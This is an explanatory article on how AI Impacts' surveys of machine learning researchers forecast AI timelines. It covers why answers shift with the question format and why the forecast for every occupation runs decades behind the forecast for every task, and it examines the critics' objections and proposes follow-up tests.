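# How AI Impacts has handled criticism of its surveys of machine learning researchers

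## What are the AI Impacts surveys, and what do they ask?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of researchers who publish at leading artificial intelligence venues. Respondents estimate when machines will outperform people, both at individual tasks and at everything, and how good or bad the outcome will be for humanity. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey in four waves, named for the years in which researchers answered (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024). The results often appear in newspapers and in arguments about AI policy, as do criticisms of how AI Impacts obtains them.

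### The four waves

The series began as a joint effort of AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and political scientists at Yale. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) argued in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that policymakers needed some idea of what was coming and when, because self-driving vehicles might replace millions of driving jobs within a decade and AI would raise new problems in policing and war. Trends in computing hardware and in performance on particular tasks already offered some evidence, and the team wanted to add researchers' expectations. It wrote its questions after interviewing machine learning researchers.

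AI Impacts ran its next wave six years later, in 2022. In 2019 another group, including some of the 2016 team, had surveyed a similar population but reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI. Much of its data is therefore not directly comparable with the ESPAI's, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In its own waves AI Impacts has kept the old questions almost word for word and mostly added new ones, so that changes in the answers can be read as changes in opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, reports the 2022 and 2023 waves together. Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for that work.

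In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts wrote to authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (known in 2016 as NIPS) and ICML. For 2023 it added ICLR, a third machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The table's 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, which summarised AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* after it came out in September 2026.

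| Wave | Fieldwork | Venues sampled | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 authors | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), 2018 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, a random half of 2021 authors | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | AI Impacts' website, August 2022; JAIR, October 2025 |
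| 2023 | October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 authors | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | Preprint, January 2024; JAIR, October 2025 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six, 2023 authors | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | AI Impacts, September 2026 |

The response rate is the share of people invited who answered at least part of the survey. In 2023, answering one question was enough to count. The 2023 and 2024 rates use different denominators. Of the 20,066 emails sent in 2023, 1,607 bounced or failed, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) bases its 15% rate on the 18,459 addresses that worked. Over all addresses, the rate would be just under 14%. The 10% for 2024 is 2,052 divided by all invitations sent, so on the same basis the drop between the last two waves is slightly smaller than the one from 15% to 10%. The 2024 count falls from 2,052 to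 1,580 because AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

The size of the survey is one reason for its fame. Time (2024), profiling Grace, called the 2023 wave the largest of its kind. AI Impacts now makes the same claim for the 2024 wave on its home page, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 people who answered a year earlier. But the surveys drew attention well before the samples were large. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method published in October 2025, Grace reports that the paper on the first wave was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. AI Impacts lists ten citations of the 2022 wave on its results page, including five in the *New York Times* and one each in *The Economist*, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico. As Portfolio notes, the number people quote most is the probability that researchers put on human extinction or something about as bad.

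### Every task, or every occupation

In each wave of its survey, AI Impacts has shown some respondents one description of a world in which machines can do everything people do for a living, and shown others a different description of it.

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". Grace and colleagues meant the term to capture what people loosely call human-level or general AI. They adapted it from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose definition required a machine only to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. The ESPAI definition is much more demanding, so other things being equal it should produce later forecast dates.

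Respondents first read a definition of a fully automatable occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is then the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than a human worker.

Both definitions come with two instructions. Respondents should ignore aspects of the work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and they should "think feasibility, not adoption". A hospital may keep its surgeons for decades after a machine could replace them, because of law, habit or patients' preferences, but that should not affect the answer. For the HLMI question, respondents are also told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so someone who expects a world war to halt research should set that expectation aside.

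Respondents predicted that the two events would happen decades apart, even though the events seem similar, since an occupation is a set of tasks.

### Years or probabilities

Respondents give each forecast as three pairs, each with a year and a probability, rather than as a single date. The survey uses two methods to collect these pairs.

In the fixed-years format, AI Impacts supplies the years and respondents supply the probabilities. For HLMI, respondents are asked, in substance, how likely it is to exist in 10, 20, and 40 years. (For other milestones, the last figure is 50. The 40 was a mistake in an early wave, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the waves would match.) In the fixed-probabilities format, AI Impacts supplies the probabilities, and respondents estimate in how many years there will be a 10%, 50%, and 90% chance that HLMI exists.

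The surveys ask for forecasts in two formats. Some respondents are given fixed years and asked for probabilities, while others are given fixed probabilities and asked for years. Those given fixed years make systematically later forecasts, although the format should make no difference to someone with consistent beliefs. For example, a researcher who thinks the chance of HLMI is 10% within ten years, 50% within twenty and 90% within forty could express the same view in either format. Grace and colleagues saw the difference in every forecasting question of the first wave and in their earlier pilot studies. They found no clear guidance in the research literature on which format gives more accurate answers, so they kept both and averaged over them.

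### One respondent's path through the 2023 questionnaire

A researcher with a paper at ICML in 2022 would have received an email in October 2023 announcing the AI Impacts survey, and an invitation a few days later. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for what AI Impacts estimated would take about 15 minutes.

The software then randomly assigns her one of the two formats, say fixed probabilities, which she keeps to the end because switching halfway would confuse people. It also randomly assigns her to HLMI or FAOL. She is more likely to get HLMI, for which AI Impacts had 1,714 usable forecasts after cleaning, compared with 774 for FAOL. If she gets FAOL, she first forecasts when machines could take over the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. Next, she names an occupation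 that she thinks would be among the last that machines could take over and gives years for that. She then answers the question about all occupations. Respondents assigned to HLMI skip these steps and go straight to the question about every task.

Early in the survey, about half the respondents rate eleven worrying scenarios, including deepfakes, inequality caused by AI, and rulers who use AI to control their populations. The others see something else at that point. On the third page, all respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Extinction first appears here, as an example of the worst outcome. Respondents must answer this question to continue.

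Each respondent also receives four out of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, and says when each will be feasible. A task is feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. The survey assigns other questions at random too. One asks whether users of AI systems in 2028 will be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices (912 answers), and another asks what pace of progress would make the respondent most optimistic (675). A question about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, had three versions, each given to roughly 300 people. About half the sample considered an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about machines that pursue badly specified goals, and about half said how much priority society should give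 to research on AI safety. Near the end, each respondent gets one of three wordings of a direct question about extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power, then some questions about themselves.

AI Impacts assigns questions at random for two reasons. It can ask far more questions than one person would be willing to answer, because each respondent gets only some of them. It can also test how wording affects answers. Respondents are randomly assigned different versions of a question, called question variants, so the groups should hold much the same views on average, and a large gap between their answers suggests that the wording caused it. AI Impacts kept all the variants in later waves because the first wave had shown how much they mattered.

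One drawback of this design is that some groups are small. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, and in 2022 the two direct questions about extinction had 149 and 162 answers. Results from groups this small are noisy, even when the survey wave as a whole is large. Readers can also mistake questions that people weren't shown for questions they refused to answer. In the survey of 2,778 people, one question had 655 answers because the software showed it to only about a quarter of respondents, but a reader could conclude that the other three quarters refused it. AI Impacts reports that most questions went, by design, to between 5% and 50% of respondents.

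### Three terms the critics use

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently depending on how it is put. Patients, for example, view an operation more favorably when told that nine in ten survive it than when told that one in ten die. The gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities is clearly a framing effect, because the two formats are logically equivalent. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is a framing effect only to the extent that the two definitions describe the same event, and Grace and colleagues leave open whether respondents read them that way.

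Non-response bias is error that occurs when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. A low response rate makes this bias possible but doesn't prove it exists. In a hypothetical survey, if one invited researcher in five is deeply worried about AI, and the worried reply at twice the rate of the rest, a third of the replies will come from worried researchers. Sending more invitations won't correct that. If both groups reply at the same rate, even a 10% response gives a fair picture. The same problem can arise when people skip a question or leave the questionnaire partway through, which survey researchers call item non-response.

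AI Impacts takes its headline dates from the aggregate forecast, a single curve that combines all the respondents' answers. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, showing how the probability of HLMI rises over the years, and then average the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which that average reaches 50%. If three researchers gave HLMI by 2047 a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance, the average would be 50% and the reported date would be 2047, though only one of them would have named that year as their own 50% date. A headline such as "researchers expect HLMI by 2047", which is the result of the 2023 survey, therefore suggests more agreement than there is.

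### What the critics object to

Grace's own view is that most criticism of the method comes from "basic misunderstandings". She does concede some weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*: the forecasts are inconsistent across wordings, it is unclear which catastrophes respondents have in mind, and nobody can fully eliminate non-response bias. The objections in dispute are these:

- Researchers give later dates when AI Impacts fixes the years than when it fixes the probabilities.
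- They expect machines to master every occupation decades after every task, which is hard to make coherent.
- The headline date depends on how the analysts fit and average the answers.
- Authors at a handful of academic venues may be the wrong people to ask.
- Most of those invited do not reply, and the ones who do may be unusually worried about AI or unusually interested in it.
- The extinction questions may draw out alarming numbers, through their wording or because people handle small probabilities badly.
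- Skill at AI research is not skill at forecasting, so the dates may be worth little.
- Short summaries of the results hide how widely the answers scatter.

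## Why do researchers give later dates when asked for probabilities than when asked for years?

In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked for years (the fixed-probabilities format) collectively forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away. Those who were asked for probabilities (the fixed-years format) collectively forecast a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random and had 875 usable forecasts in years and 837 in probabilities, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to one group happening to contain more sceptics.

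The combined HLMI date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The format of the question made a bigger difference to the date than that. Grace and colleagues do not explain why the format has this effect.

### How large the effect is

The evidence from 2016 comes from a regression, which estimates how much each of several characteristics contributes to a result while holding the others constant. Grace and colleagues related the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date for HLMI to the question format and to the respondent's gender, citations, seniority and region. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34. Since e to the power −0.34 is about 0.71, a researcher who would have implied 40 years in the fixed-years format would be expected to name about 28 in the fixed-probabilities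 format. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044), and the range within two standard errors of it runs from almost no difference to a halving of the number of years. Region mattered more in that wave. Researchers with a first degree from North America gave dates nearly three times as far off as those with one from Asia.

The 2016 and 2023 figures don't show that the effect grew, because they were calculated differently. The 2016 figure compares individual researchers after adjusting for their backgrounds, while the 17 and 34 years of 2023 come from two combined curves with no such adjustment. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2022, but the two dates they give as an example are from 2023.

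AI Impacts also used both formats for the narrower tasks and the occupations, and the effect appears there too. Grace and colleagues give its size only for HLMI, though anyone could work out the rest from their published anonymised data. If the dates for tasks also doubled, which is uncertain, the difference would often be only a few years, because researchers expect most of the tasks soon.

### One researcher, two dates

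An invented case makes it easier to see what has to happen for the dates to come apart. Suppose a researcher gets the fixed-probabilities format and answers as follows:

- 10% chance of HLMI in 10 years
- 50% chance in 20 years
- 90% chance in 40 years

Her 50% date is 20 years away, and no calculation is needed, because she has named it.

Now suppose she had been given the fixed-years format instead. To be consistent, she would have to answer 10%, 50% and 90% for years 10, 20 and 40. But she thinks about each year afresh and answers 10%, 30% and 60%. Her 50% date now lies between years 20 and 40. If her probability rises in a straight line between those years, it gains 30 percentage points in 20 years, or 1.5 points a year. Rising the 20 points from 30% to 50% therefore takes about 13 years after year 20, which puts her 50% date about 33 years away. A gamma curve, the smooth shape that AI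 Impacts fits to each person's answers, gives very nearly the same result.

So the same person could forecast HLMI in 20 years or in 33, depending on the question format, and neither set of answers would look odd by itself. The inconsistency would show only if someone compared that person's answers in both formats, which isn't possible in the ESPAI because each respondent sees only one.

### What could cause it

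One possible explanation is that researchers are reluctant to give high probabilities. A researcher may hesitate to answer 90% about a machine that has never existed, however distant the year. In the fixed-probabilities format, the question supplies the 90% and she only has to name a year. If this reluctance is the cause, the two formats should roughly agree on the 10% date and diverge at higher probabilities, as they do in the invented case. The published data would allow that comparison, but the pattern would not show which format distorts the answers. Researchers who supply years might instead be giving too narrow a range and naming a 90% year that is too soon, which would produce much the same result.

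Some of the gap may also come from the analysis. Respondents state their 50% date directly in the fixed-probabilities format, but in the fixed-years format analysts usually have to infer it from a curve through three points, which may all be far from that date. For example, a sceptic might give HLMI a 5% chance by year 10, 10% by year 20 and 25% by year 40. Her answers stop at year 40, so her 50% date has to be extrapolated. Extending a straight line through her last two answers puts it at about year 73, while a gamma curve fitted to all three puts it nearer to year 80.

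The tasks have the opposite problem. In the 2023 combined forecast, all but six of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance within ten years, which is the earliest date the fixed-years respondents were asked about. A researcher who gives laundry-folding robots an 80% chance within ten years might think the chance reaches 50% in three years or in eight, and her answers do not show which.

A simple test compares the two groups' answers without fitting curves. A researcher who gives 20 years or fewer as the time until a 50% chance should, if asked about year 20 instead, give a probability of at least 50%. So the share of the fixed-probabilities group who name 20 years or fewer should match the share of the fixed-years group who give at least 50% for year 20. If the shares match, the curve fitting is responsible for the gap. If they don't, the researchers are answering the two questions differently,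 and better curves won't remove the gap.

People tend to suggest anchoring first, meaning that a number someone has in view pulls their estimate towards it. The obvious anchors in the fixed-years format are the years themselves, but anchoring on those alone can't fully explain the gap if the fixed-years dates are later across the board. For tasks that researchers expect within five years, an opening question about year 10 could well pull the dates later. But for FAOL, which the combined 2023 forecast puts 93 years away, the years on offer are 10, 20 and 50, and anchoring on those should pull the dates earlier. A subtler kind of anchoring might still explain the gap, for instance if respondents treat the three years as "soon", "middling" and "late" and give low, middling and fairly high probabilities to match, whatever the years are.

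AI Impacts could easily test for anchoring by showing half of the fixed-years group years 10, 20 and 40 and the other half years 20, 50 and 100, then comparing the implied 50% dates. The survey's accidental difference in end points, year 40 for the HLMI question and year 50 for the others, can't be used to test for anchoring because no question was asked with both.

Asking in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 90% also suggests that it eventually will. Some respondents objected by typing "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100,000,000 years. Other sceptics might just enter a large round number. In the fixed-years format, a sceptic can answer 5%, 10% and 15% without committing to HLMI ever arriving.

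Finally, some people may misread the fixed-years question. It asks for the chance that HLMI exists *by* each year, so the three probabilities should be cumulative. Someone who instead divides 100% among the periods might enter 20% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 50% for the twenty after that. She means that HLMI has a 50% chance of existing by year 20, but the analysts will read her answer as 50% by year 40. In preparing the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found 196 respondents, about 7% of the total, whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities. They deleted those answers. Seven of the 196 had also given fixed-years answers that added up to exactly 100%, and they deleted these too, presumably because they suspected this misreading. They could have missed people whose shares rose every time, as in the example above. Still, they caught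 so few that misreading probably explains only a little of the 17-year gap.

None of these explanations has been properly tested in the ESPAI. Psychologists noticed the difference before AI Impacts did. Grace and colleagues cite two earlier works, both co-written by Thomas Wallsten, that document it for other kinds of forecast.

### Do respondents have a forecast to report?

Random groups of more than 800 researchers gave different dates depending on the format. Groups that large would have given nearly the same date if most researchers had a settled forecast and answered carefully, so at least a good many must have lacked a settled forecast or answered carelessly.

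The most likely explanation is that researchers arrive with a loose impression, something like "a few decades, but who knows", and work out numbers only when asked, so the format of the question affects their answers. This fits with how little thought many respondents had given the matter. In 2016, a third said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when HLMI would be developed. In 2023, Grace and colleagues report, only 7.6% had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. A useful check would be whether the gap between formats is smaller among those who had thought extensively about it. If the gap vanished, unfamiliarity would seem to be the cause, whereas if it stayed the same size, the problem would be in how people generally translate beliefs about the future into probabilities.

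But the answers also reflect more than the questionnaire's format. Within the fixed-probabilities format, Grace and colleagues compared 2022 with 2023 using a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme answers. The 50% date for HLMI moved about 12 years closer, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. The format effect cannot have produced this shift, because the question was the same in both years. In 2023 the fixed-years date was 34 years away, compared with a *combined* figure of 37 years in 2022. Fixed-years answers run later than combined ones, so the fixed-years date has almost certainly moved closer too. Researchers seem to think that HLMI has come closer, but they lack a stable view of how close it is.

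The difference between "2047" and "2045" is meaningless if a different layout of the same question moves the date by 17 years. A fall of more than a decade between two waves that used identical questions is much harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues themselves list the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the combined ones.

### Keeping both formats

AI Impacts reported the effect itself, publishing the first wave's HLMI curve for each format next to the combined one. It explains in its *FAQ* that it kept both formats in later waves because of that finding, and no source describes them as a concession to critics.

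The procedure has since stayed much the same. The software assigns respondents to the two formats in equal numbers, and the analysts give the formats equal weight. The 2023 headline date of 2047 comes from this weighting and falls between the two groups' forecasts of 2040 and 2057.

AI Impacts could have used a single question format. When it designed the first wave, other recent surveys of HLMI dates used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who studied forecasting used fixed years. The 2023 headline date would have been 2040 with fixed probabilities alone and 2057 with fixed years alone, and in either case readers would have had no way to know that the choice mattered. By randomly assigning respondents to the two formats, AI Impacts exposed the problem and measured it.

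Using the same mix of question formats in each wave also makes the waves easier to compare, because a change in the combined date can't come from a change in the mix. AI Impacts applied the same reasoning to the reworded 2019 survey. The size of the framing effects it had seen was one reason not to compare those results directly with its own.

Combining the formats is harder to defend as a way to fix the inconsistency. AI Impacts says in the *FAQ* that it has taken care to mitigate the inconsistency by using several wordings, and combining the answers is a sensible hedge for someone who must publish a single number. Suppose one format captures what researchers believe and the other distorts it, but nobody knows which is which. An analyst who picks the wrong one will be 17 years out. The combined date, 24 years away, is 7 years from one answer and 10 from the other, so it can't be out by more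 than 10.

Averaging the two formats reduces the error only if they push dates in opposite directions. If both push dates in the same direction, the error remains. If the fixed-probabilities format is accurate and the other is not, equal weighting moves the correct date of 2040 seven years too late. Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally because they had no basis for any other choice, and the confidence interval around 2047 does not reflect that uncertainty. The interval covers variation in which researchers happened to answer, so a larger sample will narrow it without bringing the two formats' dates, 2040 and 2057, any closer together.

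### Asking the same people twice

The obvious follow-up is to ask each respondent the question in both formats. The present design puts each format to a different group, so it shows only the overall gap between the groups. Having both answers from each person would show how individual differences produce that gap. Perhaps nearly everyone's date shifts by a moderate amount, or perhaps most researchers are consistent and a minority give very different dates. In the second case, the analysts could report the consistent researchers' answers separately and see whether the main result changes.

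Better still, AI Impacts could show respondents where their own answers conflict. The researcher in the invented case would learn that she had given HLMI even odds of arriving within 20 years and also within 33, and could say which answer she stands by or give a third date. If most people in her position chose the earlier date, AI Impacts would have a reason it now lacks to weight the formats unequally. If most chose a date midway between the two, equal weights would seem less arbitrary.

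If AI Impacts asked each respondent for both years and probabilities, people might remember their first answer and convert it, so their consistency would be an artefact. Asking for both could also confuse people, which is why AI Impacts chose one format per person. To make conversion less likely, it could randomise the order and put the second version at the end of the questionnaire, or in a separate email some weeks later. The first answers alone would still reproduce the existing comparison between groups, so the main series would lose nothing, but the questionnaire would take longer and some people might not come back for the second part.

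Even a perfect version of this study would only show which format better expresses what researchers believe, and their beliefs may be wrong. Finding out which format gives more accurate forecasts requires waiting to see what happens. In the first wave, researchers who answered in May and June 2016 gave probabilities for what AI would be able to do within ten years, and that period ended in mid-2026. Some tasks had as few as 24 respondents, with only about half in each format, so a single task would prove little. All 32 tasks together might show whether the researchers who gave years or those who gave probabilities were more accurate.

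## Why is "every occupation" expected decades after "every task"?

In the 2023 survey, researchers collectively gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. That 69-year gap is much larger than the effect of asking for probabilities instead of years, which made the HLMI date 17 years later. A similar gap between tasks and occupations appears in every wave.

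| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio. Other sources differ by a year or two. AI Impacts first gave the HLMI date from the 2022 wave as 2059, and Grace and colleagues attribute the later change to 2060 to small changes in their code and data cleaning. A prediction-market page about the FAOL date in the next wave gives 2138 instead of 2136 and 2048 instead of 2047, citing the appendix of their preprint.

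The gap has narrowed in years since 2022, but not as a ratio. In 2016, FAOL was expected in 120 years and HLMI in 45, so FAOL was less than three times as far away. By 2024, FAOL was expected in 74 years and HLMI in 18, which made FAOL about four times as far away.

The FAOL dates have also varied more between surveys than the HLMI dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date shifted by one year, while the FAOL date shifted back by 28 years, to 2164. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so much of that change could be chance. The fall from 2164 to 2116 in the next survey is harder to attribute to chance, because Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant drop among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.0052).

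The exact year 2116 means little, because the analysts had to extrapolate well beyond the fixed-years answers, which stop at year 50. But the curve fitting can't have created the whole gap. The 10% dates for 2023 fall well within the period that respondents considered, and they are already a decade apart, at 2027 for HLMI (4 years away) and 2037 for FAOL (14 years away). Grace and colleagues also reported that, among the 2016 respondents who named years themselves, the median answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

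### What makes the order strange

A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts, controls bleeding and explains the result to the family. If machines could do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than she does, it's hard to see what would be left of her occupation. Coordinating these tasks and responding to unexpected events are also part of her work, so they count as tasks too. The FAOL definition also treats an occupation as a task, since it refers to machines that "carry out the task" for any occupation.

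On this reading, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It might even arrive earlier, because HLMI requires machines that *can* do the work, whereas FAOL requires only that people *could build* them. The probability of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as that of HLMI, but the researchers' collective answers put it lower.

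Each respondent sees only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicts herself. But the average researcher would be inconsistent if she answered each question the way the randomly chosen group that saw it did.

Even if combining tasks into a job is a separate problem that could remain after machines have mastered every task, that doesn't explain why solving it should take most of a century. Once HLMI exists, machines are better than people at every task in AI research and engineering, so they could work on the remaining problem themselves.

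Other answers in the survey also make a long delay hard to believe. One question about an intelligence explosion asked respondents to assume that HLMI already existed and estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within a given time. Grace and colleagues report median answers of 10% for two years after HLMI and 60% for 30 years. Being vastly better at all professions requires higher performance than FAOL does, although the question leaves out cost. So when researchers think about tasks and professions together, most consider 30 years probably long enough to get from one to the other, which is less than half the gap between the 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL.

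The combined 2023 forecasts put even some single occupations later than "every task". They put HLMI, the point when machines can do every task, 24 years away. The hardest of the 39 narrower tasks, solving a famous open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, and the forecasts for machines doing the work of surgeons and AI researchers were later still.

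### Checking the explanations

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. In their preprint, they suggest several differences between the questions that might have produced it, and the questionnaire and the other answers allow a rough check of each.

One possible reason is that only the researchers asked about HLMI have to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a disruption should therefore allow for it only if she is asked about FAOL, which would make her FAOL date later.

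The expected disruption would have to be enormous to explain the gap, though. The HLMI group gives a 50% chance by 2047. The FAOL group gives 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% for 2047. If the condition were the only difference, researchers would have to believe that disruption will prevent HLMI in about 70% of the futures in which undisturbed science would have produced it by then. The real FAOL curve may be higher, but even if it reached 20% in 2047, the figure would be 60%. Some researchers may be that pessimistic about the next two decades, but it seems unlikely that the typical researcher is, or that most respondents noticed the missing sentence and adjusted for it.

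A survey from 2019 also suggests that the details of a definition have little influence on the dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from 296 of the 2,652 authors they contacted from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. The survey defined "human-level machine intelligence" as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is much easier to satisfy than HLMI, because up to a tenth of tasks can remain out of reach, and the machines only have to beat the median worker and don't have to be cheaper. Yet the combined 50% date was 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got when they recalculated the HLMI date from the 2016 survey with their own method.

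The comparison is imperfect because three years separate the two surveys. Researchers may have come to expect later dates in the meantime, which would have hidden the effect of the easier definition. A second part of the study provides weak evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues asked the 2016 respondents again, using the original HLMI definition and its no-disruption condition. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

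Zhang and colleagues mention the no-disruption condition only for this smaller group. If the main sample didn't see it, leaving it out evidently didn't push their date decades beyond the 2016 one. But main-sample respondents given fixed probabilities named dates 57% closer than those given fixed years. Researchers seem to respond much more to the format of a question than to the exact conditions in a definition.

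Another explanation is the order of the questions. Before respondents reach the question about all occupations, they forecast when four specific ones will be automated and name another that they expect to be among the last, so they have just thought about some of the hardest cases. Nothing prompts the HLMI group to think of a difficult task.

The order of the questions could easily add decades to the forecast. Someone who has just predicted that judges will be replaceable in 80 years can't consistently say that all occupations will be replaceable in 30. She might well have said 30 if the question about all occupations had come first. If so, the later date may be the more considered one, because a forecast about every occupation should depend on the occupation that is hardest to automate. An HLMI forecast should likewise depend on the hardest task, but the HLMI group isn't reminded to think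 about hard tasks.

But question order can't explain the whole gap. Respondents give their dates for surgeons and AI researchers before they have to think of a last occupation, and those dates are already later than the HLMI date. Picturing a whole job, even a single one, seems to make researchers more cautious than the phrase "every task" does.

Grace and colleagues suggest, based on their experience testing the questions, that some respondents may have been thinking about adoption, which would push the date for full automation later. Both definitions include an instruction to consider only what is feasible, but "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which machines have actually taken the jobs.

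This mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, states that the FAOL estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the questionnaire's definition does not require deployment. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and human researchers checked and revised it. The error is therefore weak evidence of how machine learning researchers read the question in 2023, but it shows that people who study the subject can miss the misreading when they review a draft.

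However, the FAOL group gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. If everyone in the group had been thinking about adoption, that would mean a 10% chance that machines would actually take over all work within 14 years, including work that people prefer other people to do. That would be a remarkable forecast from the supposedly more cautious group, so probably only some respondents were thinking about adoption. AI Impacts could find out how much the misreading matters by asking another group directly when machines *will* do all the work. If the answers resembled the FAOL answers, the misreading would look like a major cause of the gap. If they were much later, most FAOL respondents had probably followed the instruction.

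Physical work is another possible explanation. Researchers may think of tasks as things done on a computer but of occupations as including manual labor. They would then expect FAOL, but not HLMI, to require advances in robotics.

The other answers give this explanation little support. In the 2023 combined forecast, folding laundry had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and installing the electrical wiring in a new home had a 50% chance within 17. Proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal took longer, at 22 years. Respondents also named the occupation they thought machines would be able to take over last, and Grace and colleagues sorted these answers into standard job families. The most common was computing and mathematics, the family closest to respondents' own work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with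 49, and arts, media and sport with 39. Some healthcare jobs, such as surgery and nursing, need dexterity, but neither construction nor repair work made the top five.

Researchers may also read "task" narrowly, even when they don't limit it to computers. In machine learning, a task usually has a specified input, a desired output and a way to score the result, as in translating a sentence or labelling an image. Occupations are less clearly defined. A manager, for example, has to decide which problems matter, work with people who want different things and deal with the consequences for years. A researcher who thinks of HLMI as success on every well-specified task could reasonably expect it long before FAOL.

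In 2023, researchers expected HLMI in 24 years and the hardest of the 39 narrower tasks in 17 to 27 years. HLMI therefore falls among the hard tasks, as we'd expect if researchers took "every task" to mean "everything of roughly this kind".

A separate calculation also gives an early date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area had happened since they began working in it. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks a fifth of that progress happened in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is right, because each researcher considered only one area of AI, and AI won't reach human level in every area until it does so in the slowest one. Areas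 of AI research are also more like collections of narrow tasks than like occupations, so the calculation may have the same limitation as the HLMI question.

The narrow reading of "task" and the order of the FAOL questions seem the most plausible explanations, and both could contribute. The narrow reading would make the HLMI date too early for anyone who wants to know when machines can do whole jobs, and the question order would make the FAOL date later by drawing attention to the hardest jobs. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the missing condition and thoughts of adoption could each widen the gap too.

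### Putting both questions to the same people

AI Impacts has never asked the same respondent both the HLMI and the FAOL question. Asking both would be the most direct way to find out whether researchers think they are forecasting two different events. Half of a test group could answer the question about tasks first, and half the question about occupations. Each respondent would then answer the other question and, if their two dates differed by more than a few years, explain why in a sentence or two.

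The explanations would probably be more useful than the dates. A respondent who writes that surgeons will keep their jobs because patients trust them is thinking about adoption. One who writes that machines will pass every test long before anyone can leave them in charge of a department is probably reading "task" narrowly. If a respondent sees no reason for the difference and changes one of her answers, that would show that the difference was a framing effect in her case. The answer she changes would suggest which question she had considered less carefully.

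People who see the questions side by side might assume that researchers wouldn't ask about the same thing twice, and so invent a distinction between them. Comparing only people's first answers would avoid this, as with the two question formats.

Researchers could also put the questions to the same people at different times. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey three years later, and 84 replied, so some researchers will answer again after that long. But they could match answers for fewer than 84 people, so the sample shrinks quickly. They also repeated the HLMI question rather than asking about FAOL.

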